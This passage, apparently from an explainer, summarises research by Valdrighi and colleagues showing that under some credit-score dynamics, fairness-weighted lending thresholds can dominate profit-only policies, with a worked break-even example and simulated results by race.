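where $L$ is the lender's loss on the old data, $F$ measures unfairness and $\lambda$ is the weight on fairness. On the old data, each of these policies is Pareto-optimal, so the lender can't reduce its loss without increasing unfairness. The policy then acts once. Repayments raise scores, defaults lower them, and refusals may lower them too. Valdrighi and colleagues apply the same thresholds to the changed population and measure both quantities again. One weight dominates another if its policy now does at least as well on both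 and better on one.

Two measures of unfairness are compared. The egalitarian measure is the difference between the groups' refusal rates, as in demographic parity. The Rawlsian measure, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the refusal rate of the group refused more often.

The main result comes from applicants on whom the lender just breaks even. Suppose a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 5, so the lender breaks even on average when the chance of repayment is 83.3 per cent. If repaying raises a borrower's chance to 95 per cent, the next loan is worth 0.70. Approving the first loan is therefore worth 0.58 in the next round, after allowing for the risk that the borrower defaults on the first. A refused applicant is worth nothing, since the lender will refuse them again. Lowering the threshold slightly therefore costs almost nothing at first and brings in profit later.

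With the Rawlsian measure, a small weight on fairness lowers the threshold only for the disadvantaged group. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that some fairer policy dominates every policy with a weight close to zero if approving break-even applicants makes them cheaper to serve later than refusing them would. With the egalitarian measure, the lender may also raise the other group's threshold and turn away profitable borrowers, so the gain on one group has to outweigh the loss on the other.

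They tested this with 500,000 simulated applicants based on American credit scores, 12 per cent of them Black. A default subtracted 150 points and a refusal subtracted 50. When a repayment added 37.5, 75 or 150 points, fairer policies dominated every policy with a Rawlsian weight below about 0.09, 0.19 or 0.27 respectively. At these weights, the threshold for Black applicants fell from about 655 to about 620, 580 or 550, and the threshold for white applicants didn't change.

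The egalitarian results were less favourable to fairness. As the weight approached 0.4, the lender raised the threshold for white applicants from about 600 to 700, and its later loss was lowest when it ignored fairness. Return parity is also egalitarian, so this result is more relevant to a lender that has to equalise lending rates.

The comparison leaves out the loss from the first round of loans. This loss is negligible close to the break-even point, but it may not be negligible for some of the thresholds above, which are about 100 points below the lender's own choice. The model also covers only one round of change.

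These results use a loss based on the lender's profit. When Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that repayments never raise borrowers' scores, putting more weight on fairness never reduced this profit-based loss. It did reduce a loss that counts classification errors, even though Black borrowers had become less qualified.
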